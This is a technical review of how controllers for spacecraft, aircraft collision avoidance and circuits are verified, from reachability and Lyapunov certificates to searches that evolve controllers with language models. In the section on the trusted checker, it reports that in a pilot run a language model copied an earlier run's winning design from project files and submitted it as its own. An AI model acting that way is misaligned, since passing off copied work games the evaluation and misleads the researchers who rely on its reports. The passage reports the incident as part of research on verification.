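Evans and Armellin applied Taylor polynomials to the harder question of how close a spacecraft gets to its target, whenever that happens. Their controller was a network with five hidden layers of 32 neurons, trained to steer the spacecraft there in the shortest time. They put the network into the equations of motion and approximated the flight with fourth-order polynomial functions of the starting position. From these they derived a polynomial for the closest approach and bounded it using intervals.

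The starting positions covered an area of 110 by 300 metres. For an acceptable approach, the remaining distance $r$ in metres and speed $v$ in metres per second had to satisfy

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{r^2}{5^2} + \frac{v^2}{0.01^2}\right) \le 1.$$

The method split the area wherever it estimated that the polynomials were too inaccurate, and ended up with 35 pieces. Thirty met the requirement, which made 92.2% of the area safe by this assessment. In the worst of the other five, the bound was 2.33. The bound may be too loose, so a spacecraft starting there wouldn't necessarily miss.

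The result covers flights lasting over three hours and, unlike simulation, includes the starting positions between samples. However, it is not a proof, because Evans and Armellin only estimate the error of the polynomials. They measure how quickly the terms shrink from one order to the next, fit a curve and extrapolate to the first missing term, so the true error could be larger than their estimate.

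### Certificates and their conditions

Even an exact reachable set normally covers only a limited time. A certificate can cover unlimited time. Suppose that the closed loop follows $x' = f(x)$ and that its target is 0. A Lyapunov function $V$ must satisfy

$$V(0) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0 \text{ for } x \ne 0, \qquad V(f(x)) < V(x) \text{ for } x \ne 0.$$

If $f$ and $V$ are continuous and $V$ grows without limit far from the target, every trajectory converges to 0. In continuous time, the last condition becomes $dV/dt < 0$ along every trajectory.

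For the toy plant with $u = -0.5x$, the earlier choice $V(x) = x^2$ meets all three conditions. Its value falls to a quarter at each step, so after $n$ steps

$$V(x_n) = 0.25^n\, V(x_0).$$

From $x = 1$, ten steps bring $V$ below one millionth and $x$ below 0.001. The proof needed only one line of algebra about one step, and it holds for all later steps. The contrived controller with a narrow spike fails the same check because at $x = 0.805$, $V$ rises from about 0.65 to 1.97. Any sound verifier that checks the third condition for every $x$ must therefore reject the certificate.

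A Lyapunov function can be too much to ask for. If a disturbance $w$ of size up to 0.5 acts on the plant, it can push the state from 0 to 0.5, so $V$ no longer always falls. The state still stays in bounds, and a barrier function can prove this. A barrier function $B$ must satisfy

$$B(x) \le 0 \text{ at every start}, \qquad B(x) > 0 \text{ at every unsafe state}, \qquad B(x) \le 0 \Rightarrow B(x') \le 0,$$

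where the last condition must hold for every allowed disturbance. Here $B(x) = x^2 - 1$ works. If $x$ lies between −1 and 1, then $0.5x + w$ has size at most $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$. The system can never cross from the region where $B \le 0$ into the unsafe region, although it may never settle down either.

Many tasks require both safety and arrival. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, set out conditions for a combined certificate, with constants $\alpha > \beta \ge \gamma$ and $\varepsilon > 0$:

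- $V(x) \ge \gamma$ everywhere
- $V(x) \le \beta$ at every start
- $V(x) \ge \alpha$ at every unsafe state
- $V(x) - V(f(x)) \ge \varepsilon$ wherever $V(x) \le \beta$ and $x$ is outside the goal.

The value starts at $\beta$ or less and keeps falling, so it can't reach $\alpha$, and the system never enters an unsafe state. Since the value falls by at least $\varepsilon$ at each step and can't go below $\gamma$, the system must eventually enter the goal.

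In the undisturbed toy plant, let the goal be $|x| \le 0.1$ and let states with $|x| \ge 1.1$ be unsafe. Then $V = x^2$ satisfies the conditions with $\alpha = 1.21$, $\beta = 1$, $\gamma = 0$ and $\varepsilon = 0.0075$. This guarantees that the state reaches the goal within 134 steps. It actually needs at most four, so a valid certificate can give a very loose bound on arrival time.

Mandal and colleagues report that such a certificate, trained together with a controller, proved both safety and arrival for a version of the docking problem.

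### Induction over several steps

The barrier condition is a form of induction over single steps, but a useful quantity sometimes gets worse before it gets better. For example, a spacecraft drifting away from its target has to brake before it can approach, so its distance from the target rises for a while even under a good controller. In such cases, engineers can use $k$-induction, which considers $k$ steps together.

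Mandal and colleagues tried this on spacecraft docking. For every state in a chosen region, they wanted to prove that after some number of steps $k$, either the distance to the target or the speed had fallen by at least $\varepsilon$. If the distance never fell, the speed would have to keep falling by at least $\varepsilon$ until it was negative, which is impossible. The spacecraft must therefore eventually start moving towards the target.

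Their region covered positions up to 25 metres from the target along each axis and velocities up to 0.2 metres per second. They began with 25 subregions and split those that took too long, ending with 71. The verifier proved the property in all of them, with $k$ between 1 and 12. Half the subregions took under two seconds each, but one took more than an hour.

The proof required a different controller. Verification of the original network, which had two layers of 256 neurons, was slow and found counterexamples in many regions for every $k$ the researchers tried. In one counterexample, the spacecraft moved steadily away from a target about 0.7 metres away and turned around only after many steps. The researchers cut each layer to 20 neurons, replaced the smooth activation functions with ReLUs and changed the reward to favour direct approaches. They also trained the new network on starting positions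 within 5 metres instead of 150.

Even then, they had not proved that the spacecraft arrives. They would also need to prove that once it starts moving towards the target, it keeps getting closer, and they left this for later work.

They had also tried three reachability methods on the same problem without success. One divided the states into cells and drew an arrow from each cell to every cell the spacecraft could enter next. The arrows formed loops, even after they divided the cells further, because a path through the cells can join pieces of different trajectories. The tool therefore could not rule out that the spacecraft would circle forever, even though there may be no real trajectory that follows such a loop.

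### Linking one decision to unlimited time

In differential dynamic logic, engineers write a controller and a plant as a single program that can contain differential equations. The expression $[\alpha]\,\psi$ means that $\psi$ is true after every possible run of program $\alpha$, and a star means any number of repetitions. A typical safety claim is

$$\text{start} \rightarrow [(\text{control};\ \text{plant})^*]\ \text{safe}.$$

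To prove safety, someone supplies an invariant $J$, a condition that holds at the start, survives each repetition and implies safety. The control part can be an envelope, which lists every allowed action for each state instead of naming just one. An envelope for a car following another might always allow full braking, but allow acceleration only when the gap is large enough.

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) presents VerSAILLE, a method that verifies a network using a control envelope already proved safe. If the network chooses an action the envelope allows in every state where $J$ holds, the envelope's safety proof also covers the network, for unlimited time. The remaining task is to check a property of a single decision, which ordinary network verifiers are built to do.

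For the toy plant, the invariant is $-1 \le x \le 1$, and the envelope allows any $u$ that keeps $x + u$ in the same range. A verifier then has to prove that

$$-1 - x \;\le\; u(x) \;\le\; 1 - x \quad \text{for all } x \text{ from } -1 \text{ to } 1.$$

The rule $u = -0.5x$ passes and $u = -2.5x$ fails. The earlier property, that $u$ pushes towards zero, was also about one decision, but nobody had proved that it was the right property to check.

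For real vehicles, the allowed actions usually depend on squares and products, such as a stopping distance that grows with the square of the speed. Most network verifiers can handle only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore wrote a second program, Mosaic, which approximates the nonlinear conditions with linear pieces and passes the resulting problems to an existing verifier. It then tests every apparent counterexample against the original conditions. In an aircraft example, a naive translation could have produced 39 trillion separate problems, but Mosaic produced about 19,000.

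The researchers also trained a network to steer an airship. It performed very well on average, but their analysis showed it was unsafe in large parts of the input space because certain unlikely gusts could make it fail.

### Aircraft collision avoidance: the tables

Aircraft collision avoidance is the best-studied case, partly because similar controllers exist both as tables and as networks. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X to warn pilots of an approaching aircraft and tell them how to avoid it. Its best-known version gives vertical advice, such as "do not climb" or "descend at least 1,500 feet per minute".

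Engineers computed its tables by dynamic programming. They wrote a model of how aircraft move, assigned penalties to collisions and unnecessary alerts, and had a computer work backwards from the end of an encounter to find the advice with the lowest expected penalty in each state. The tables are therefore partly designed and partly the result of search, since people chose the model and the penalties but not the individual entries. The method does not guarantee that every entry is safe.

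Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, worked out the positions and speeds at which a piece of advice is safe, and checked their reasoning with a theorem prover. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) gives the form of the simplest theorem:

$$(\text{init} \land L) \rightarrow [((\text{advisory};\, ?L \;\cup\; \text{skip});\ \text{acceleration};\ \text{motion})^*]\ \text{no collision}.$$

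The condition $L$ is true if the pilot can follow the current advice forever without a collision. In each repetition, the system either issues new advice that satisfies $L$ or keeps the old advice. The pilot then accelerates as advised, and both aircraft move.

The theorem doesn't cover the tables, so engineers have to compare them with $L$ separately, just as VerSAILLE compares a network with an envelope. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, an earlier version of the work, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues discuss cases where the actual ACAS X system's advice conflicted with the theorem. Some conflicts may be harmless, because the simplest version of $L$ requires one piece of advice to be enough forever, whereas the real system can correct its advice a few seconds later. The later paper therefore includes follow-up advice.

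The proof took hundreds of hours of human interaction with the prover, according to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022). It surrounds each aircraft with a flat cylinder and models the encounter from the side. It also assumes limits on how pilots respond, and the earlier proofs severely restricted the other aircraft's manoeuvres. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) relaxes that restriction by treating the encounter as a game in which the other aircraft makes its own decisions.

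### Aircraft collision avoidance: the networks

Teuber and colleagues analysed neural networks trained to give vertical advice in place of tables like these. There was one network for each previous advisory, each with six hidden layers of 45 neurons. The envelope and the invariant came from the first theorem of Jeannin and colleagues.

The analysis covered height differences up to 8,000 feet, vertical speeds up to 100 feet per second and times to conflict between 6 and 40 seconds. The other aircraft stayed in level flight, and the analysis ignored the advisory "clear of conflict". Under these conditions, the analysis proved that the networks for "do not climb" and "do not descend" were safe for unlimited time. Each proof took less than half an hour.

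The other six networks were unsafe. The program listed every region of counterexamples, from 5,259 for one network to 49,428 for another. In one counterexample, the system tells the pilot to climb, then to descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more. Six seconds later, the two aircraft come dangerously close. A less complete analysis of cases where the other aircraft was also climbing or descending found counterexamples even for the two networks that had passed.

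ARCH-COMP uses smaller vertical networks, with five hidden layers of 20 neurons, and covers only ten seconds. The aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above the other one and is descending. It must never come within 100 feet of the other's altitude, whichever acceleration the pilot chooses from those the advice allows. The tools checked a simplified version in which the pilot always chooses either the middle acceleration or the worst one.

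| Initial descent | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 ft/s | Proved | Proved |
| 22.5 ft/s | Proved | Violation |
| 25.5 ft/s | Violation | Violation |
| 28.5 ft/s | Violation | Violation |

The second row shows how much an assumption about the pilot can matter. The last two rows reveal little about the networks, because no controller could have met the specification when starting 129 feet above the other aircraft and descending at 25.5 feet per second. Even with the hardest upward acceleration in the benchmark, a third of gravity or about 10.7 feet per second squared, the aircraft is 108.9 feet above after one second and 99.5 after two. The specification also ignores horizontal distance, and the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from a conflict when the ten seconds end, so these violations aren't near-collisions.

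The 300-neuron networks from VNN-COMP belong to ACAS Xu, a version of ACAS X that gives horizontal advice to unmanned aircraft. Each of the 45 networks takes the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds as input, and outputs either "clear of conflict" or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Since Reluplex, researchers have tested nearly every verifier on ten properties of these networks. The 186 competition problems cover four properties for all 45 networks and six for one network each.

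One property requires that the network not output "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. A network that alternated between left and right turns would satisfy this property at every decision, but its aircraft would still fly almost straight at the other one.

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) examined the closed loop. They rounded the network's inputs to a grid, so that all states in a cell receive the same advice, and worked backwards from collisions to find which cells could lead to them. When a backward path reached a possible starting state, they refined the grid. Eventually they found collisions that also happen with the original networks, without rounding.

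In one of these runs, the networks keep advising a weak right turn while the distance falls from about 4,200 to 2,500 feet. They switch to a strong right turn only at about 2,300 feet, which is too late. The assumptions favoured the networks, since the sensors were perfect, the advice was followed immediately and the other aircraft flew straight.

Teuber and colleagues object that a method based on rounding analyses a substitute for the network. That would matter for a proof of safety, but not for a collision that the original networks reproduce. Bak's *CAREER* (2024) proposes rounding as a general method for controllers with few inputs. He and Sheikhi also published closed-loop test problems that include a simulated F-16 in *ACAS Xu Benchmarks* (2023).

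Jeannin and colleagues found questionable advice in the designed tables too, so the evidence doesn't show that the tables were safe and the trained networks were not. They studied vertical advice, whereas Bak and Tran studied horizontal advice from an early prototype. A network trained to copy a table can also copy its mistakes, and none of these studies measured how many of the networks' failures came from the tables.

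### Limits that apply to designed controllers

No algorithm can decide, for every hybrid system, whether it will ever reach an unsafe state, because a hybrid system can act as a computer. A state variable can store a whole number $m$ as the value $2^{-m}$. Halving the variable adds 1 to $m$, doubling it subtracts 1, and comparing it with 1 tests whether $m$ is zero. Marvin Minsky proved in the 1960s that a machine with two such counters and a list of instructions can run any program. If the system enters the unsafe state exactly when the program stops, then deciding whether it ever reaches that state means deciding whether the program ever stops. Alan Turing had already proved that no algorithm can do this for every program.

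Even if someone designed such a controller by hand and could explain the purpose of every rule, the general problem would still be undecidable. However, the construction needs variables with unlimited precision, which no physical machine has, and many particular systems are easy to verify. For a ReLU network with a proved polynomial envelope, an algorithm can always settle VerSAILLE's one-decision question, though it may take a very long time.

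Certificates can be hard to find even for short equations. Take

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + xy, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -y.$$

Every trajectory converges to zero, because $y$ decays and then $x$ does too. But from $x = 1$ and $y = 20$, $x$ first climbs to almost nine million. A Lyapunov function must be larger at the start than at this peak. The peak grows exponentially with the initial $y$, which is faster than any polynomial in $y$. Amir Ali Ahmadi, Miroslav Krstic and Pablo Parrilo proved in 2011 that this system has no polynomial Lyapunov function.

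The system $\dot{x} = -x + xy$, $\dot{y} = -y$ is stable from every starting point, but no polynomial Lyapunov function proves it, so a program that searches only among polynomials, as many do, will fail. The function $V = \ln(1 + x^2) + y^2$ works, and anyone who knows calculus can check it in a few lines. Mathematicians have proved that stable systems of this kind always have a Lyapunov function. Their constructions generally use the system's complete trajectories, which engineers usually can't calculate, so knowing that a Lyapunov function exists may not help them find one.

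## The view that the search should produce the proof

Finding a certificate can take an expert weeks, but checking one is often routine. Supporters of this view want the search to find the certificates. An untrusted search may propose anything, including a proof for each controller, as long as a small trusted checker decides what to keep. In 1997, George Necula proposed something similar for software, called proof-carrying code. A stranger supplies a program with a proof that it obeys the recipient's safety rules, and the recipient checks the proof instead of trusting the stranger.

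This view partly answers Flint's worry, since nobody needs a description of a controller's parts if the search produces a proof along with the controller. It also goes further than saying that a controller's origin is irrelevant. A verifier that receives a finished network has to handle whatever the search produced, whereas a checker that is part of the search eliminates the candidates it can't handle.

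Suppose, for example, that the search keeps only controllers that interval arithmetic can prove safe after splitting on the sign of $x$. The toy rule $u = -0.5x$ passes. Its padded version behaves identically but fails, because for $x$ between 0 and 1 interval arithmetic gives a range of −1.5 to 2 for the next state. The search therefore favours controllers that are easy to verify, because the checker is crude.

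### Circuits that stay correct while they shrink

Vasicek and Sekanina (2011), in *Formal Verification of Candidate Solutions for Post-Synthesis Evolutionary Optimization in Evolvable Hardware*, applied the idea to logic circuits. They took working circuits from SIS, a conventional design program, and used evolution to remove gates. Each step made one random change, and a SAT solver then checked whether the mutant computed the same function as the original. Mutants that failed this check got the worst possible score, and the rest were scored by their number of gates, with fewer being better.

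Earlier researchers had usually tested each candidate on every possible input, which limited them to about 20 inputs. For parity circuits, the average time to evaluate one candidate was:

| Inputs | Testing every input | SAT solver |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.13 ms | 0.35 ms |
| 18 | 11 ms | 0.72 ms |
| 24 | 1.3 s | 0.90 ms |
| 32 | about 9 minutes (estimated) | 1.35 ms |

On 11 standard benchmark circuits of 67 to 1,408 gates, 12 hours of search removed between 17% and 58% of the gates that SIS had left. Vasicek and Sekanina report an average saving of 37.8%, although the savings they list for the 11 circuits average about 33%. Running the conventional tools repeatedly on their own output soon stopped helping. But those tools are much faster, and the researchers warn that the SAT check may be too slow for some circuits, such as multipliers.

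Vasicek's later version, which uses quick random tests, removed an average of 34% of the gates from 100 circuits in 15 minutes each. About 0.5% of the mutants computed the right function, so the search depends on rejecting faulty ones quickly. It made almost no progress on the five circuits where random tests missed most of the faulty mutants.

Garvie and Thompson, in *Low Overhead Self-Checking Combinational and Sequential Circuits Designed by Evolution*, wanted circuits that detect their own faults while running, with an extra output that switches on whenever a fault makes another output wrong. Engineers usually do this by building the circuit twice and comparing the results. Garvie and Thompson's search instead started from a working circuit and added the fault detection. To score a candidate, a simulator forced each gate in turn to a constant 0 or 1 and counted the errors for which the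 extra output stayed off.

On eight small benchmarks, the evolved circuits needed on average 42.0% of the extra gates that duplication would need. On five of those benchmarks, the evolved circuits averaged about 31%, compared with 73.2% for the best earlier designs, some of which missed more than 5% of faults.

The evolved version of one benchmark, b1, has nine gates, three more than the original, whereas duplication would have added 13. With three inputs and nine gates, it has only $8 \times 18 = 144$ combinations of input and fault, so simulating them all comes close to a proof for one fault at a time. For circuits with memory, Garvie and Thompson also relied on 10,000 random input sequences, which is testing rather than proof. They couldn't fully explain how one of these circuits works, but they could still select for fault detection and measure it.

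### Programs evolved against a model checker

All these searches began with a working circuit. A yes-or-no check is of little use to a search that starts from random candidates, because they all fail and the check can't rank them. In 2008, Gal Katz and Doron Peled addressed this by evolving short programs and scoring them with a model checker. Their main task was mutual exclusion, in which two processes share a resource that only one may use at a time. The score distinguished programs that broke a requirement on every run from those that broke it on some runs and those that never broke it, so the search could improve a program that was still wrong. It rediscovered known algorithms and later found new ones, all only a few lines long.

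CryptOpt, which Joel Kuepper and colleagues published in 2023, searches for faster cryptographic code. It starts with a program from Fiat Cryptography, a compiler that has a machine-checked proof of correctness and whose output all major web browsers use. CryptOpt makes random changes to the processor instructions, such as reordering them, times each version on the actual hardware and keeps the fastest. A checker then proves that this version computes the same function as the original. The checker also has a machine-checked proof of correctness, so a bug in the search can't get a wrong program accepted.

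No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent. CryptOpt's developers avoided this obstacle by designing the search and the checker together, so that the search makes only changes the checker can verify. CryptOpt can also leave the proof until the end, because every change is meant to preserve what the program computes, so the program the search selects should pass. This approach rarely works for controllers, because almost any change to a controller's numbers changes its behaviour.

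### A learner and a verifier taking turns

The usual method for neural controllers, counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, alternates between two programs. A learner trains a controller and a certificate, such as a Lyapunov function, until the certificate's conditions hold at a set of sample states. A verifier then searches for a state where they fail. If it finds one, it adds that state to the samples and the learner trains again. If it proves that there is none, the loop stops with a controller and a proof.

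The contrived controller with a spike at $x = 0.805$ shows how a round works. With $V(x) = x^2$, the conditions hold at all 201 sample points except $x = 0$, where $V$ only has to be zero. The verifier returns $x = 0.805$, where $V$ rises, and the learner has to remove the spike there. The next controller could have a spike at 0.815, which also lies between sample points. Learners tend to produce smoother functions than this, but in general the loop is not guaranteed to finish.

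FOSSIL 2.0, a tool by Alec Edwards, Andrea Peruffo and Alessandro Abate, uses such loops to produce Lyapunov and barrier functions along with controllers. Its verifier is an SMT solver, which extends a SAT solver to formulas that include arithmetic. Users therefore have to trust both the solver, which is a large program, and the conversion between the network's rounded numbers and the solver's numbers.

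In the master's thesis *Correct-by-Design Synthesis of Neural Network Controllers*, van der Velden (2020) combined the alternation with an older method that divides the state space into cells, works out which cells each action could lead to, and stores a safe action for every cell. The resulting table is correct but can be too large for small embedded computers. In the new method, a neural network replaces the table, and training alternates with a check on the cells. Van der Velden applied it to four kinds of system, including a rocket and a voltage converter.

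### Proof-carrying evolution

*Proof-Carrying Evolution* (Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues, October 2026) is the most detailed test of this view so far. The researchers searched for spacecraft controllers together with their certificates, and fixed the mathematical form of both in advance so that the search chose only numbers. For docking, the controller was $u = Kz$, where $z$ holds the spacecraft's position and velocity in a plane and $K$ contains eight numbers. The certificate was a quadratic function $V(z) = z^\top P z$, and the search also chose the numbers in the matrix $P$.

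The docking search ran for 24 generations with 28 candidates in each. Every third generation, a language model received the best candidates so far and proposed eight new ones. The other candidates came from small random changes drawn from a bell curve. The search ranked certified candidates above all others, kept six candidates as parents, and accepted only a certified candidate as the final result.

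Each condition on a docking certificate says that some quadratic expression is never negative. The checker proves this by rewriting the expression as a sum of squares, using exact fractions. For example,

$$2x^2 + 2xy + y^2 = 2\left(x + \tfrac{1}{2}y\right)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}y^2,$$

which can't be negative because both coefficients on the right are positive. If the last term on the left were $\tfrac{1}{3}y^2$, the final coefficient would be $-\tfrac{1}{6}$, and the checker would reject the candidate. This takes milliseconds.

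For the best run of each method, a program then turned the fractions into a proof for Lean, a proof assistant whose small core, the kernel, checks every step. Because every candidate had the same form, the program could write these proofs by filling in templates, without the language models.

### Three tasks

In the docking task, the spacecraft starts just over a metre from its target. Its speed may never exceed $0.2 + 0.5 \times \text{distance}$, in metres and seconds. The score was the number of one-second steps within which the certificate guarantees arrival, meaning that the combined size of the remaining distance and speed is at most 0.02. If $V$ shrinks at least by a factor $\rho$ at each step and is never less than $\alpha\|z\|^2$, then

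$$\alpha\|z_n\|^2 \le V(z_n) \le \rho^n V(z_0).$$

The guaranteed time is the first $n$ at which the right-hand side drops to $\alpha \times 0.02^2$ or below for every starting state. For the toy plant with $u = -0.5x$ and $V = x^2$, $\rho$ is 0.25 and $\alpha$ is 1, so the guaranteed time from $x = 1$ is six steps, which is also the actual time.

The pursuit task replaces the passive target with one that can thrust in any direction at up to 0.01 metres per second squared. The certificate shows that $V(z') \le \rho V(z) + \delta$ whatever the target does, so in the long run $V$ can't stay above $\delta/(1-\rho)$ by any fixed margin. This gives a radius within which the pursuer ends up. For one controller, the guaranteed radius was 0.0286, but the strongest attack in 5,003 steps of simulated evasion reached only 0.0133, so either the guarantee is loose or the attack was weak.

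In the attitude task, the controller must turn a rigid body to a chosen orientation. No continuous control law can do this from every starting state, so the score was the largest initial error, in degrees, for which the certificate guarantees that $V$ keeps decreasing. The search ran these checks in rounded arithmetic, and all 158 final designs were later confirmed in exact arithmetic.

The table shows the median of about 20 runs for each method:

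| Method | Docking (steps) | Pursuit (radius) | Attitude (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With GPT-6 Astra | 38.5 | 0.02857 | 105.2 |
| With GPT-5.6 Sol | 38 | 0.02960 | 98.5 |
| With Claude Opus 5.5 | 68.5 | 0.02986 | 102.0 |
| With gpt-oss-120b | 95 | 0.04009 | 99.9 |
| Random changes only | 152 | 0.04140 | 98.7 |
| Best standard method | 52 | 0.03388 | 105.2 |
| Certificate optimiser | 40 | 0.02862 | – |
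| Hand-tuned controller | – | – | 126.9 |

The two leading models beat the standard methods on docking and pursuit in every run. Most of their lead came from better certificates. The standard methods choose certificates by textbook rules. When Jain and colleagues added a conventional optimiser that fitted the certificate to the score, the optimiser nearly matched the models. In one pursuit design, however, replacing the evolved certificate with a textbook one without changing the controller increased the guaranteed radius from 0.02857 to 0.04522.

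On attitude control, every method's median result fell short of the hand-tuned controller's. The researchers had deliberately started these searches from weak designs. When Opus wrote all the proposals instead of about one in five, its median rose to 115.7 degrees, and one run reached 128.2.

### Checking during the search or afterwards

The experiment most directly relevant to this view used random changes instead of a language model. Jain and colleagues ran the search on docking 20 times and ranked candidates by a simulated cost that combined fuel use, arrival time and speed-limit violations. They checked certificates only at the end, and none of the 10,120 new designs passed. They then repeated the runs with the same cost and the same kind of random changes, but reserved half the parents' places for certified designs. This time 515 of the 10,120 passed.

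The zero is less informative than it looks, because the certificate's numbers had no effect on the cost in the unchecked search, so a good controller could easily have a bad certificate. The researchers therefore tried to find a new certificate for each of the 9,399 controllers that had passed a basic stability test, and succeeded with two. The same procedures found certificates for controllers in the starting population, so the procedures weren't simply too weak.

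Every stable linear system has a quadratic Lyapunov function, so the obstacle was almost certainly the speed limit. A quadratic certificate defines an ellipsoid of states, which must contain the three starting states. Every state inside it must obey the limit, including states the spacecraft never visits from those starts. A controller can therefore obey the limit on every simulated flight and still have no suitable ellipsoid.

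Failing to find a certificate therefore doesn't make a controller unsafe. For three exact starting states, an engineer could also prove safety by simulating each flight in exact arithmetic until it enters a small ellipsoid around the target that lies within the speed limit and that the spacecraft can't leave. Each flight would reach the ellipsoid in a finite number of steps, so the simulation could be part of the proof. The certificates in the experiment prove more than this, since they cover every state in a larger region.

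The linear-quadratic regulator, a standard controller computed from a textbook formula, failed in the same way. It was stable and broke no limit in simulation, but the researchers found no safety certificate for it. Search alone therefore can't explain the failures. Both the formula and the unchecked search optimized for average performance without taking the ellipsoid into account.

Requiring a certificate doesn't have to make performance worse. In a smaller study, with two runs per model, language models controlled the whole search and tried to lower the simulated cost. Three recent models found certified designs with costs between 0.73 and 0.76, compared with 1.31 for the uncertified regulator.

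The docking experiment is good evidence that a search can move toward controllers that a given checker can't verify, even when the controller is just eight numbers. It is little help in settling the dispute over internal structure, because people had fixed the structure and the search couldn't complicate it. The templates for the Lean proofs also depended on that fixed form. When Jain and colleagues removed 11 of the template proofs and asked gpt-oss-120b to rewrite them, it completed none in 88 calls. They didn't try a stronger model on those 11.

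### How small the trusted part is

The argument for this view depends on the checker being right, and Jain and colleagues found two mistakes in their own checker. With a shrinking factor of 0.99996, ordinary rounded arithmetic gave a guaranteed time of 10,000 steps, while exact arithmetic gave 10,001. More seriously, the original audit of the Lean proofs relied on a log that a proof file could forge, and it accepted a "proof" of a false statement. The researchers fixed both mistakes, and none of their reported results changed.

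A correct checker also doesn't ensure that a search produced the design it submits. In one pilot run, a language model with access to the project's files found a winning design from an earlier run and submitted it as its own. The design's certificate was valid, so the checker accepted it. The copying would matter little to an engineer who only wanted a safe controller, but it ruined the comparison between search methods, so the researchers excluded the run.

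The docking and pursuit certificates also rely on a simplified model in which thrust affects the spacecraft's velocity during a step but its position only from the next step. Jain and colleagues rechecked 24 designs with a model in which thrust acts continuously. All 24 still had a certificate, but the guaranteed radii of the six best pursuit designs grew by factors of 2.9 to 4.7, while those of the other six grew by at most 1.55. The best designs probably did so well partly because they fitted the simplified model closely.

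### Where the specification and the first design come from

A program can only be checked against a specification. Circuits and cryptographic code have the original design as a reference, but controllers rarely have one, and a search will exploit whatever the written requirements leave out. For example, mutual exclusion requires that two processes never use a resource at the same time, and a program that never lets either process use it meets that requirement. Katz and Peled therefore also required that any process requesting the resource eventually gets it. Godzik's jerking robot would likewise have satisfied a requirement never to hit an obstacle.

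Designers can also miss a requirement, but they usually notice when a controller does nothing useful. A missing requirement is more dangerous in a search, which cannot notice this. Requirements also change. When Jain and colleagues tightened the speed limit, or moved the starting points a quarter farther out, none of the docking designs from the leading methods still passed the check. Each version of the task would need a new search.

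Most of these searches also depend on a starting design from people or conventional tools. The docking runs began with 560 candidates, mostly from standard control methods, and 144 of them already had valid certificates. This is a serious limit when inventing a controller for a task that nobody knows how to solve, but it matters less when improving a controller that works. Katz and Peled's graded scores and the learner-verifier loops don't need a correct starting design, but Katz and Peled's programs were tiny, and the loops may never finish.

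### The price of each check

A search calls its checker thousands of times, so a check that is fast enough for one finished controller can be far too slow inside the search. At the speed each tool achieved when proving the quadrotor benchmark, checking 10,120 candidates on one machine would take CORA nearly four days and CROWN-Reach more than a year.

Quick filters help, such as random tests for circuits and the stability test for docking. Learner-verifier loops also save time by training on samples between calls to the verifier. Engineers can choose a form that is quick to check, as Jain and colleagues did, but that limits what the search can find. If one check takes an hour, they can run it only on a few finalists, and the docking experiment suggests that finalists chosen without the check may fail it.

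## The view that testing and run-time guards should replace proof

When a proof takes too long to repeat for every candidate, a search can use sampled inputs instead. Marchesini, Corsi and Farinelli (2022), in *Exploring Safer Behaviors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, mutated a neural controller during training to find safer versions of it. They considered formal verification too slow for that loop, so they ran each network on sampled inputs and took its smallest and largest outputs as its range. The whole procedure lengthened training by only about 4%. However, a sampled range can miss outputs that a sound verifier's range would include, even though the verifier's range may be too wide. For the toy controller with a spike at $x = 0.805$, a range taken from the 201 evenly spaced tests would miss the spike.

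Supporters of testing accept that risk because they have little choice with many controllers. A proof about a controller that steers by camera would need a description of every picture the camera might take, and nobody has one. Verifiers can prove that small changes to one picture barely affect a network's output, but Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) point out in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* that this doesn't establish where the vehicle ends up after many pictures. A system's size is also less of an obstacle to testers, because they only have to run it.

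### What a clean record proves

Suppose that a controller fails each independent trial with probability $p$. It passes $n$ trials in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Running 3,000 trials without a failure supports a claim of at most one failure in 1,000 trials. For a failure rate per hour, the required test time is likewise three divided by the rate. A common target for life-critical systems is one failure in a billion hours. Demonstrating that rate would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years.

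Engineers must also test the chosen controller on new trials that played no part in choosing it. Suppose a search scores 10,000 candidates on 100 trials each, and every candidate really fails 5% of the time. About 59 of them will pass all 100 trials by luck. The search picks one of these, and the formula then gives an upper limit of 3% on its failure rate, below the true rate of 5%.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, used this kind of arithmetic to make an argument about all software. A program doesn't wear out. It is either correct or incorrect, but its inputs are unpredictable, so its errors appear at random. A single copy of a program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing per ten-hour flight would run for over a million years on average before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still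 take 114 years.

They also examined two possible shortcuts, one of which is to fix each bug as engineers find it and extrapolate the falling failure rate. In one program, the share of inputs that caused failures fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. On that trend, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one alone would take hundreds of thousands of years.

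The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. For ultra-reliable systems, testing whether versions fail independently takes as long as testing the whole system.

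These calculations do not depend on who or what wrote the software, so a searched controller is at no statistical disadvantage. But the makers of designed systems never relied on such statistics alone. They also offered evidence about process and structure, such as reviews, a reason for each part, and the structural coverage that aviation standards require. A searched controller usually lacks much of that evidence, so developers who also give up proof depend heavily on the statistics that Butler and Finelli found inadequate.

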